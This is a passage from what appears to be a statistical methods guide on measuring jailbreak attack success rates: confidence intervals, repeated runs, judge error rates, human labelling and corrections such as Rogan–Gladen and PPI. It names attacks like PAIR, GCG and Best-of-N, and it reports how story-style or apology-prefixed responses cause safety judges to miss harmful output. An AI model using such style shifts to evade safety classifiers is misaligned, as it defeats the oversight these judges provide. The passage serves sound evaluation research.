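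Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because the people who build jailbreak datasets write and select the prompts rather than sampling them at random from everything that attackers ask. The interval accounts only for variation among prompts that the same process could have produced. Beyer and colleagues note that real-world requests may come from a different distribution.

### Small tests and extreme rates

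The multiplier of 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked this approximation by simulating thousands of tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and known success rates, then counting how often the interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger for smaller tests.

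The method does not work when every attack fails or every attack succeeds. With no successes in 50 prompts, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 7%.

For a single run of the worked example with 106 successes, the Wilson interval (46.1% to 59.8%) and the normal approximation (46.1% to 59.9%) are nearly the same. With five runs, the simplest method is to average the outcomes for each prompt and then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages, as Miller advises. For the results in the table above, the standard error is again 3.46 percentage points.

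### Why 1,000 verdicts are not 1,000 observations

Five runs of 200 prompts produce 1,000 verdicts, but using n = 1,000 in the formula for a proportion would treat them as coming from 1,000 different prompts with one run each. The resulting standard error, √(0.2491/1,000) or 1.58 points, would be wrong here because when a prompt always succeeds, running it four more times adds no information about other prompts.

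The pooled standard error of 1.58 is wrong for both quantities an evaluator might want. For new prompts, the standard error should be 3.46, more than twice as large. For the same 200 prompts, it should be 0.35. The pooled figure is more than four times the correct size in this case because it includes lasting differences between prompts as random variation between runs.

The intraclass correlation measures how much repeated results overlap. It is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, here 0.95. Pooling R runs as if their verdicts were independent understates the variance for new prompts by a factor of 1 + (R − 1) × 0.95, which is 4.8 for five runs. The 1,000 verdicts therefore give about as much information as 1,000/4.8 = 208 independent ones, only slightly more than the 200 from a single run.

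*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in a test of programming ability, running 16 models five times on 99 recent LeetCode problems at temperature 0.3. On average, 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. The median intraclass correlation was 0.74, and the pooled interval was about half the right width for new problems and twice the right width for the fixed set. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across the models, so the worked example is at the consistent end. Coding tests may have more very easy and very hard items than jailbreak tests, so these figures are only a guide.

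Monteuuis and colleagues used a pooled interval in their study of attack seeds. Their appendix enters 5,000 prompt-seed pairs into the Wilson formula as if they were independent, although the study seems to have used only ten prompts. Whichever number of prompts is right, pooling makes the interval much narrower for an attack that succeeds half the time:

| Number entered in the formula | 95% Wilson interval at an ASR of 50% |
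|---|---|
| 5,000 (1,000 prompts × 5 seeds) | 48.6% to 51.4% |
| 1,000 (prompts only) | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| 50 (10 prompts × 5 seeds) | 36.6% to 63.4% |
| 10 (prompts only) | 23.7% to 76.3% |

The right interval for new prompts lies between the pooled one and the one that counts only prompts. Each seed produced a new attack prompt for the same request, so the five outcomes probably agree less than they would have if the researchers had replayed one attack prompt. But the outcomes still share a request, and some requests are much harder to get past a model's training than others.

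Prompts can also overlap with each other. Miller cites MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but grouping the versions of each question raised it to 1.62. For a reading test with several questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error. A jailbreak test that rephrases each request in ten ways needs the same grouping.

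It is less clear whether to group results by topic. SORRY-Bench has ten requests in each of 44 categories, and a model that refuses one request for medical misinformation will probably refuse others. If the categories are a sample of possible harms, the evaluator should group the results by category. If the claim is only about those 44 categories, the categories are fixed, and only the choice of requests within them is random.

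### More runs or more prompts

Suppose an evaluator can collect only 1,000 responses but has unlimited prompts. Five runs of the same 200 prompts have a standard error of 3.46 points for new prompts, but one run of 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 1.58. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows more generally that, with T responses in total and M for each prompt, the variance is (M × V_between + V_within)/T, which is lowest when M is 1.

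New prompts are not free, though, because someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs that gives the most precise result for a fixed budget:

best number of runs = √[(V_within / V_between) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of running an existing prompt once more)].

In the worked example, the first ratio is 0.053, so five runs per prompt would be the best use of the money only if a new prompt cost about 470 times as much as another run of an old one. For a typical model in the coding test, a new prompt would have to cost between 73 and 88 times as much.

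How much more compute a new prompt takes than another run depends heavily on whether the evaluator repeats the attack's search in every run. According to Beyer and colleagues, PAIR can use up to 60 responses each from the target model, the attacking model and the judge, or 180 in all. Replaying a finished attack prompt needs only one response and one verdict. If the search accounts for most of the compute, a new prompt takes about 90 times as much as another run, and the best number of runs in the worked example is about two. GCG needs 256,000 passes through the network, compared with about 500 to write one long response, and the best number rises to about five. If every run repeats the search, another run takes nearly as much compute as a new prompt, and one run per prompt is best.

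More runs help most when the outcomes for each prompt vary a lot from run to run. Miller works through a case in which the success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Unlimited runs would cut the variance by two-thirds in that case, and five runs would cut it by 53%, compared with 4% in the worked example. An evaluator can tell which case applies by dividing the squared run-to-run standard deviation by p(1 − p)/n. This gives 0.625/12.46, or 5%, for the worked example and about 67% for Miller's. A small standard deviation is therefore a reason to add prompts rather than runs.

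More runs are the right choice, however, when a source of chance affects a whole run. If each run searches for one piece of attack text and uses it on every prompt, luck in that search doesn't average out over prompts. Only more searches would reduce this error, and a test with 10,000 prompts and one search would still have all of it. More runs are also the right choice when the claim concerns a fixed set of prompts, or when the evaluator has run out of suitable prompts.

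Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt to label each prompt more reliably. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, the label of a single response matched the majority label of five responses 90.3% of the time, and the majority label of three matched it 94.8% of the time. The added reliability matters to a developer who wants a list of the requests that a model fails on, but it matters less for the ASR, because chance successes and chance failures partly cancel.

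Repetition is also more valuable when comparing two models on the same prompts, because the difficulty of the prompts largely cancels out. Wang found that in such comparisons the variation in a model's answers was typically larger than the variation due to the choice of questions.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared these choices in a safety test. It used 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and varied the judge model and the wording of its instructions. Going from one judge and one wording to three of each cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. However, the repetitions were repeated verdicts on the same responses, so the result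 is good evidence against asking the same judge eight times but little evidence about the value of getting new responses from the target model.

Lowering the target model's temperature is a poor way to reduce the spread between runs, because it may well make the estimate less precise. Miller considers true-or-false questions where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Temperature 0 turns every probability above one half into 1 and every other into 0, so V_within falls to zero but V_between triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. With 200 such questions and five runs, the run-to-run standard deviation would fall from 2.9 points to zero, while the standard error for new questions would rise from 2.4 to 3.5 points. Longer responses don't follow this rule exactly, because temperature 0 selects the most likely next word rather than the most likely verdict.

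## Checking the judge against human labels

The 13-point bias in the worked example comes from the judge. To measure this kind of error, someone has to read a sample of the responses and compare the judge's verdicts with their own.

### How the judge's errors change the ASR

Two rates describe a judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge marks as harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly harmless responses that it marks as harmful. For a test with one response per request, Chouldechova and colleagues show that

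expected ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

The first term is the real successes that the judge recognises. The second is the harmless responses that it wrongly adds. In the worked example the TPR is 0.95 and the FPR is 0.25, so the expected ASR is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.38 + 0.15 = 53%. An average run looks like this:

| | Judge marks harmful | Judge marks harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
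| Truly harmful | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Truly harmless | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Total | 106 | 94 | 200 |

The judge misses four real successes and adds 30 false ones, so its count is 26 too high, or 13 points.

The standard deviation is so small that the judge is probably making the same mistakes on the same prompts in every run. If it made them at random, independently in each run, the number of judged successes would have a variance of at least 80 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 120 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 26.3, and the ASR would have a standard deviation of at least 2.6 points. Five runs would then agree as closely as these do only about one time in 60.

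The size of the bias also depends on the true rate:

bias = FPR × (1 − true rate) − (1 − TPR) × true rate.

With this judge, a model that never gave a harmful response would have an expected ASR of 25%, and one that always did would have 95%. The bias falls from +25 points to −5 as the true rate rises from 0% to 100%, and is zero only at 83%.

For any judge, the expected ASR lies between the FPR and the TPR, which allows a quick check on published figures. In Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a group of language-model judges flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in a labelled set and missed 16.4% of the harmful ones. With those error rates, the benchmark's ASR should be about 38% even if no attack ever worked. It was 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without one, so the error rates in the labelled set can't hold for the whole benchmark. The 859 labelled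 responses came from only 15 base prompts, and they may have included fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Maple and colleagues warn readers not to treat the absolute rates as precise.

### When the errors cancel

The ASR is correct on average when the judge produces as many false positives as false negatives. Suppose that a different judge in the worked example had a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.10. It would miss 12 of the 80 harmful responses and flag 12 of the 120 harmless ones, so it would report the correct ASR of 40% despite 24 wrong verdicts. Even a judge that marked 40% of the responses as harmful at random would, on average, report the correct ASR while getting 96 of the 200 verdicts wrong.

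Comparing the judge's total with a human total is therefore not enough. The wrong verdicts still matter to a developer who wants to know which requests the model fails on, or which topics it fails on most. The errors also stop cancelling when the true rate changes. If the developer reduced the true rate to 10%, the measured rate would be 17.5% with a judge that has a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.10.

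A judge's false positives and false negatives can partly cancel in practice. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six automated judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. In one set, people had labelled 73 of 330 GPT-4o mini responses as successful jailbreaks. The published scores for JailbreakBench's judging method imply that it marked 85 responses as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real ones. Its ASR would be 25.8%, fairly close to the true 22.1%, even though more than a third of the successes it reported were wrong.

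### How to label a sample

Labelling starts with a written success criterion. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a good example. Under its criterion, a response counts as a jailbreak only if it gives specific, actionable help with the attacker's original goal. A response can still count if it opens with an apology. Agreeing to help and then providing nothing harmful doesn't count, and neither does helping with a different harmful task.

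Other criteria are just as clear but lead to different labels. Maple and colleagues score whether a response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and, separately, whether it helps someone carry it out. In most categories, the top score on either scale makes the response a violation. A response that praised an act of violence without explaining how to commit it would count as a success under MLCommons's criterion and a failure under FAR.AI's. A judge's TPR and FPR apply only to the criterion the labellers used.

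The sample, or calibration set, must include judged failures as well as judged successes, because reading only the successes would reveal the judge's false alarms but not the harmful responses it missed. For two target models that often complied with harmful requests, Timm and colleagues drew 400 responses, balanced between the judge's two verdicts and spread across five types of harm. For two models that rarely complied, they drew 200 at random.

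A balanced sample makes good use of the labellers' time, but it distorts the error rates unless the evaluator weights the results. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 of 10,000 responses as successes, of which 700 are truly harmful, and misses another 300 harmful ones among the 9,000 it marks as failures. Its TPR is 70% and its FPR is 3.3%. If people label 300 responses with each verdict, they will find about 210 harmful ones among the judged successes and 10 among the judged failures. Without weights, this sample gives a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 24%. To correct the rates, each judged success in the sample should count as 1,000/300 = 3.3 responses and each judged failure as 9,000/300 = 30. FAR.AI's tables use unweighted counts, so if fewer than half of all the responses from the two weaker models were judged successes, the judge misses a larger share of harmful responses and wrongly flags a smaller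 share of harmless ones than the tables suggest.

The labellers should see the original request and the response, but not the judge's verdict or the names of the attack and target model. At least two people should independently label some of the responses. At FAR.AI, five people first labelled the same ten examples and discussed their differences. Each of the 600 responses then got one label, and a second person labelled 20% of them.

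Raw agreement between two people can be misleading, because they will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people each mark 40% of the responses as harmful, they would agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of them by chance. Actual agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of 0.79, close to FAR.AI's 0.80. If they each mark only 5% as harmful, chance agreement is 90.5%, and actual agreement of 95% gives a kappa of just 0.47.

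At MLCommons, nine people labelled the same 40 responses. Their agreement score was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two scales it is based on, so people may reach the same verdict for different reasons. One person labelled the remaining responses, so the reliability of most of the labels is unknown. Maple and colleagues also used the labelled set to choose among candidate judges. Testing the chosen judge on the same responses probably overstates its performance, because it may have been chosen partly by luck. Testing it on a separate labelled set avoids this problem.

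People make mistakes too, so the responses on which they and the judge disagree are worth rechecking. Timm and colleagues had 84 of these relabelled by reviewers who could not see the earlier verdicts. The reviewers agreed with the judge on 16 of 74 apparent misses and two of ten apparent false alarms, which lowered the share of missed successes from 28.5% to 23.6% and the FPR from 2.9% to 2.3%. But rechecking only the disagreements can only make the judge look better, because it leaves out responses that the judge and the first labeller both got wrong. Reviewers should therefore also recheck a random sample of the responses on which the two agreed.

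Finally, the evaluator should report the TPR and FPR for each attack and target model, with confidence intervals. Overall accuracy is not a substitute, because a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still distort their ASRs differently. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on two models that both have a true ASR of 50%, but the judge's expected ASRs are 60% and 46%. Error rates can also differ a lot between subgroups. FAR.AI's judge missed 33% of the successes in biology and 11% in cybersecurity.

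Small subgroups give wide intervals. The same judge flagged none of the 20 harmless responses in biology, but the 95% interval for its FPR there reaches 16%. In the worked example, labelling all 200 responses from one run would give an FPR interval of about 18% to 33%. Labelling the other four runs would narrow it only a little if the same prompts produce similar responses and the judge makes similar mistakes each time.

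### Judged successes that people rate as harmless

The most pessimistic evidence on judges comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026). They tested four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (two versions of Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen) on 100 of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection. They sent the requests directly and also used four attacks: GCG, a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide its search, PAIR and Best-of-N.

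Because most attempts fail, people labelled only the responses that an automated judge, StrongREJECT, had scored as harmful. They rated each one from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. This is a fairly generous standard for success, since it includes partial compliance and instructions that wouldn't work. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. They checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

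People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. (The paper swaps the two percentages, and its introduction gives the total as 6,442, but the counts add up to 6,642.) So only 22% of the successes StrongREJECT reported were real. This share is the judge's precision, which is 72% (76/106) in the worked example.

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used a subset of 2,746 responses with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every combination of attack and model, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy also varied with the target model. On direct requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama and 58% for the larger Gemma.

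Changing the threshold would not have helped much. For JailJudge's scores on Llama's responses, the researchers calculated the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

Every response in the study had already passed one judge, which removed most of the easy refusals, so these results don't mean that judges are right only about half the time in a normal evaluation. Suppose a judge correctly recognises 800 of 1,000 responses as refusals and is right on 55% of the other 200. Its overall accuracy is 91%, which would look good in a validation study, but all its mistakes are among the responses that are hardest to tell apart from real successes.

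The human labels cover only responses that StrongREJECT had accepted, so they can't show how many real successes it missed. Its FPR can't be calculated either, because that requires the number of harmless responses it correctly rejected. The other four judges' error rates apply only to the responses that StrongREJECT had accepted.

False successes can change which attack looks best. Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision for that attack. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before this adjustment and the lowest after it. Its long search gives the judge many chances to mark a failure as a success. But the adjustment removes false successes without adding missed ones, so it can't raise the ASR. It can also lower the ASR too much when a request has several judged successes, since only one of them needs to be real for the attack to have succeeded.

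The researchers recommend collecting several judged successes for each request, because this raises the chance that at least one is real. That works if the judge's mistakes vary from response to response. If it misjudges every response to a certain request, collecting more won't help.

### Judges that react to style

Judges make such mistakes partly because they respond to features that tend to accompany safe or harmful answers. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models which of two responses was safer, and calculated how often each judge preferred one target model to another. Repeating the test at temperature 0 changed these win rates by at most 0.6 points. Adding only an apology to the start of one model's responses changed the win rates by up to 15 points.

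The same thing happens when a judge gives a simple yes or no. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 responses in different styles without changing their meaning. Human labels stayed almost identical, but when the responses read like stories, HarmBench's classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones instead of 12%, and its FPR fell from 22% to 14%. At a true rate of 40%, the expected ASR would be 48% for the original responses and 34% for the stories. The change in style alone would turn an overestimate of eight points into an underestimate of six. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 harmful responses, but the classifier missed 12 more of them when they read like stories.

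The effect of response style differed between judges. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful responses in the story style, but its false positive rate rose from 12% to 18%. Rewriting the responses as bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges that Eiras and colleagues tested.

Attacks often change the format of a response, so they can also change the judge's error rates. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) reports tests of seven judges on Chinese responses. For two kinds of text-editing task, the median FPRs were 42% and 32%. Some judges seemed to react to the format of the task or the user's apparent intent instead of the content of the response. One judge, PolyGuard, flagged almost all the safe responses to several role-play templates. With acrostics, all seven judges had trouble recognising unsafe responses. An FPR measured on ordinary responses may therefore be badly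 wrong for a particular attack.

### Judges that do better

Some judges do much better. JADES, the best in Mu's comparison, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set of 400 responses and 95.2% of the 330 from GPT-4o mini, with FPRs of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second, with agreement of 89.5% and 93.0%.

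JADES may have had an advantage on the first set, because its developers also created that set and may have built the same idea of success into both. But it also came first on the second set, which the developers of a rival judge created. The second set contains no refusals either, so easy refusals can't explain the high accuracy there.

It is harder to say why StrongREJECT did so well in Mu's study and so badly in Schwinn and colleagues'. Mu used a version in which a large language model follows written scoring instructions, while Schwinn and colleagues used a model trained to produce the scores. The responses also differed, in that those in Mu's second set all came from one target model and no judge had preselected them as successes. An evaluator who cites a judge's published accuracy should therefore check that it was measured with the same version of the judge and on the same kind of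 responses as in their own evaluation.

FAR.AI's judge scores compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful content separately, and counts a success only if all three scores are high enough. It also had a low FPR, at 2.3%, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes. With these error rates, a true success rate of 40% would give an expected ASR of 31.9%, about eight points too low. A low FPR makes it likely that the reported jailbreaks are real, but the ASR can still be biased.

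Mu suggests that splitting the judgement into parts, as JADES and StrongREJECT do, may improve it. This is plausible, but splitting isn't enough by itself, since the MLCommons judges also work in separate steps and still flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in their labelled set.

### Agreement between judges

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators may instead take the majority verdict from a panel or from repeated runs of one judge. Repeated runs help only with mistakes that the judge makes less than half the time. If the judge has a 30% chance of misjudging a particular response, and its verdicts are independent, the majority of five will be wrong only 16% of the time. If the chance is 70%, the majority will be wrong 84% of the time. Voting makes the verdicts more consistent in both cases, but less accurate in the second.

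In practice, repeated verdicts are often far from independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked language models several times which of two answers followed an instruction better. The correlation between errors on repeated calls was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 for MiniMax judges, where 1 would mean identical mistakes. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

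Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth about

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes.

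The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. All nine members gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong. The questions were not about safety, and Kohli deliberately included many that people disagree about, so the figures may not apply to jailbreaks.

Schwinn and colleagues found the same problem with safety judges. They scored agreement among their four judges on a scale where a unanimous verdict gets 1, a three-to-one split gets 0.19 and an even split gets 0. For several requests, the average score was close to 1 even though most of the verdicts were wrong. When three judges all misjudged a response, the fourth usually did too. In one case, the fourth judge's accuracy on such responses was 17%. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, its accuracy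 would have stayed near its usual level of a little over 50%.

Disagreement between judges is more useful than agreement because it can show which responses most need a human label. But labellers still need to check some of the unanimous verdicts, or they will miss the mistakes that all the judges share.

A carefully chosen panel can reduce bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three judges that either agreed well with people or resisted tricks of style. Two of the three had opposite biases about response order. This panel was less sensitive to style than the other two they tried, but apologies and response order still affected it. To choose its members, they first had to compare all 11 candidates with human labels.

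## Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows the judge's TPR and FPR can work backwards from the measured ASR to the true rate. With one response per request, the expected ASR is TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate). Grouping the terms that contain the true rate gives

expected ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate,

so

true rate = (expected ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the worked example this is (0.53 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 0.28 / 0.70 = 40%, which is correct.

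The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Subtracting the FPR removes the 25% that the judge would report even for a model that never gave a harmful response. Dividing by 0.70 is necessary because this judge's ASR rises by only seven points when the true rate rises by ten.

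Statisticians call TPR − FPR Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. When the index is 0, the correction divides by zero and, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, the verdicts contain no information about the true rate. A low index also magnifies every other error. An error of one point in the ASR becomes 1.4 points in the corrected rate when the index is 0.7, and five points when it is 0.2.

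Correcting each of the five runs separately gives 39.3%, 40.7%, 40.0%, 41.4% and 38.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Reporting "40.0 ± 1.1" would be nearly as misleading as "53.0 ± 0.8", because all five corrections use the same estimates of the TPR and FPR. An error in either estimate shifts all five results in the same direction, so it doesn't show in the standard deviation.

### An interval that includes the labels

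Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for errors in the ASR and in both error rates. It rests on the delta method, which works out how far a small error in each input would move the result and then adds up the variances:

variance of the corrected rate = [variance of the ASR + (1 − true rate)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + (true rate)² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

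Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of truly harmless and truly harmful responses in the calibration set. An error in the FPR affects the corrected rate in proportion to the share of harmless responses in the test, and an error in the TPR affects it in proportion to the share of harmful ones.

Suppose people have labelled 100 responses of each kind for the worked example, and the claim is about new prompts. The terms in the square brackets, in squared percentage points, are:

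| Source of error | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts and variation between runs | 3.46² | 11.96 |
| FPR estimated from 100 harmless responses | 0.6² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 100 × 10,000 | 6.75 |
| TPR estimated from 100 harmful responses | 0.4² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 100 × 10,000 | 0.76 |
| Total | | 19.47 |

The square root of the total is 4.41 points, and dividing by 0.70 gives a standard error of 6.3 points. The 95% interval is 40% ± 12.4 points, or roughly 28% to 52%, which is far wider than the original result suggested but centred on the right value. With both bias and random error included, the uncorrected mean typically differs from the true rate by about 13.5 points and the corrected mean by 6.3.

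Restricting the claim to the same 200 prompts reduces the standard error only to about 5.4 points, because the judge's error rates on the responses to those prompts can differ by chance from its rates on the labelled responses.

For small samples, Lee and colleagues adjust the interval in three steps. They add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each half of the calibration set, so a judge that made no mistakes in 20 labelled cases doesn't get an error rate of exactly zero. For a similar reason, they add about two successes and two failures to the test results. Finally, they shift the centre slightly, because errors in the TPR and FPR affect the result unevenly. With 200 test prompts, the adjusted interval for the worked example is 26.6% to 52.0%. Entering all 1,000 verdicts as if they were independent would wrongly shrink it to about 30% to 48%.

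In 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates, using a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, and 200 labels, the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The ordinary interval around the judge's uncorrected rate almost never did, except at the few true rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out.

### Dividing the labels

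Lee and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two kinds of response:

harmless / harmful ≈ (1/ASR − 1) × √[FPR / (1 − TPR)].

Harmless responses should get more labels when there are more of them in the test or when the judge is worse at recognising them. The evaluator first labels a small pilot set, perhaps ten of each kind, to get rough error rates for the formula. In the worked example, the ratio of harmless to harmful labels is 0.887 × √5, or about 2, so 200 labels should cover about 133 harmless and 67 harmful responses.

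The rule assumes that the judge is nearly perfect, so that the measured ASR is close to the true rate. Using the true rate in the full variance formula gives a best ratio of 3 to 1 for the worked example. The difference hardly matters, because both ratios give a standard error of 6.1 points, compared with 6.3 for an equal split. A random sample of 200 responses, about 120 harmless and 80 harmful, gives 6.2. Random sampling is also easier, because nobody knows which responses are harmless until someone has read them.

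In the worked example, human labels would give a more precise estimate without the judge. If people labelled one complete run, their 200 labels would estimate the true rate with a standard error of 3.5 points for new prompts, compared with 6.3 points if the same number of labels were used to correct the judge. Even with unlimited judged responses, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be slightly less precise than the human labels alone.

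Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected judge does better. If it makes both kinds of mistake equally often, it must be right at least 85% of the time when the true rate is 50%, and 93% of the time when the true rate is 10%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier test of instruction following.

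### Using the same labels more efficiently

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with methods that also use the labels as direct evidence about the true rate. All of these methods assume that people labelled a random sample of the responses being scored.

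Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts the judge's average error in the labelled sample from the judge's overall rate. If the judge marks 53% of the labelled responses as harmful and people mark 40%, PPI subtracts 13 points, whatever the TPR and FPR are. PPI doesn't divide by Youden's index, so a weak judge doesn't magnify the errors.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate in the labelled sample. It then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on the unlabelled responses and its rate on the labelled ones. The fraction is larger for a better judge and zero for a useless one. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best fraction is as precise in large samples as two other methods. One is maximum likelihood, which estimates the true rate, TPR and FPR as the values that make all the observed verdicts and labels most probable.

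The other, which Chen and colleagues call the efficient estimator, measures the share of truly harmful responses separately among judged successes and judged failures. In the worked example, 76 of 106 judged successes and 4 of 94 judged failures are harmful, so the estimate is 53% × 0.717 + 47% × 0.043 = 40%.

Chen and colleagues' formulas let us compare the methods in a larger version of the worked example. Suppose the judge scores 2,000 responses, each to a different prompt, and people label a random 200 of them. The last column shows the result of reusing those 200 labels for a safer model, whose true rate is 10% but for which this judge would report 32%.

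| Method | Standard error | Estimate for the safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.0 points | 10% |
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points | 40% |
| PPI | 3.0 points | 19% |
| PPI++ and the efficient estimator | 2.6 points | 27% |

When the labels come from the responses being scored, Rogan–Gladen is the least precise method. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, it is always less precise than PPI unless the judge is perfect. They also simulated tests of 2,000 responses with 20, 100 or 200 labels and judges with a TPR and specificity (1 − FPR) of 60% to 80%. PPI++ and the efficient estimator gave the shortest intervals, typically 35% to 55% shorter than PPI's. With a 60% accurate judge, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as long as those from PPI++ and the efficient estimator. Rogan–Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased with only 20 labels, although they are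 correct on average in large samples.

The gap was just as clear on real votes from Chatbot Arena. With 10% of the votes as labels, 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI, and 27 to 30 for the three most efficient methods. But the judges were weak and seem to have added no precision, since the usual formula would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 labels alone.

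### When the labels come from elsewhere

Reusing labels from an earlier test reverses the ranking of the methods. Rogan–Gladen requires only that the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same. The other methods assume either that a judged success is as likely to be real in the new test as in the old one, or that the judge's average error stays the same, and both of these change with the true rate. Lee and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased when the true rate in the calibration set differed from that in the test.

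This advantage disappears if the judge's error rates change too. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* states the requirement for medical tests: the error rates must be unbiased for the application at hand. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies the same condition to the reuse of one calibration set across several models. If the rates have changed, the error left after the correction is

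[true rate × change in TPR + (1 − true rate) × change in FPR] / (old TPR − old FPR).

This error can exceed the original bias. For the responses that Eiras and colleagues rewrote as stories, HarmBench's classifier would give a success rate of 34% if the true rate were 40%. Correcting that figure with the classifier's error rates for ordinary responses gives (0.34 − 0.22) / (0.88 − 0.22) = 18%, which is 22 points too low, while the uncorrected figure is six points too low.

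Attacks can cause similar changes. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks that add meaningless text to a prompt may make the target model produce confused answers, which common judges tend to mistake for successes. They also cite a study whose judge flagged responses that contained only control symbols, until the researchers filtered them out.

According to a theorem in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the remaining bias depends on whether the judge does unusually well or badly on the kinds of response that become more common. A judge that is accurate on average can therefore still leave a large bias.

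Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group, and then combining the results. In a jailbreak test, the natural groups are attacks and target models. Each group needs enough labels of its own, so labeling a random sample of the new responses and using PPI++ is often simpler.

### Multiplying by precision

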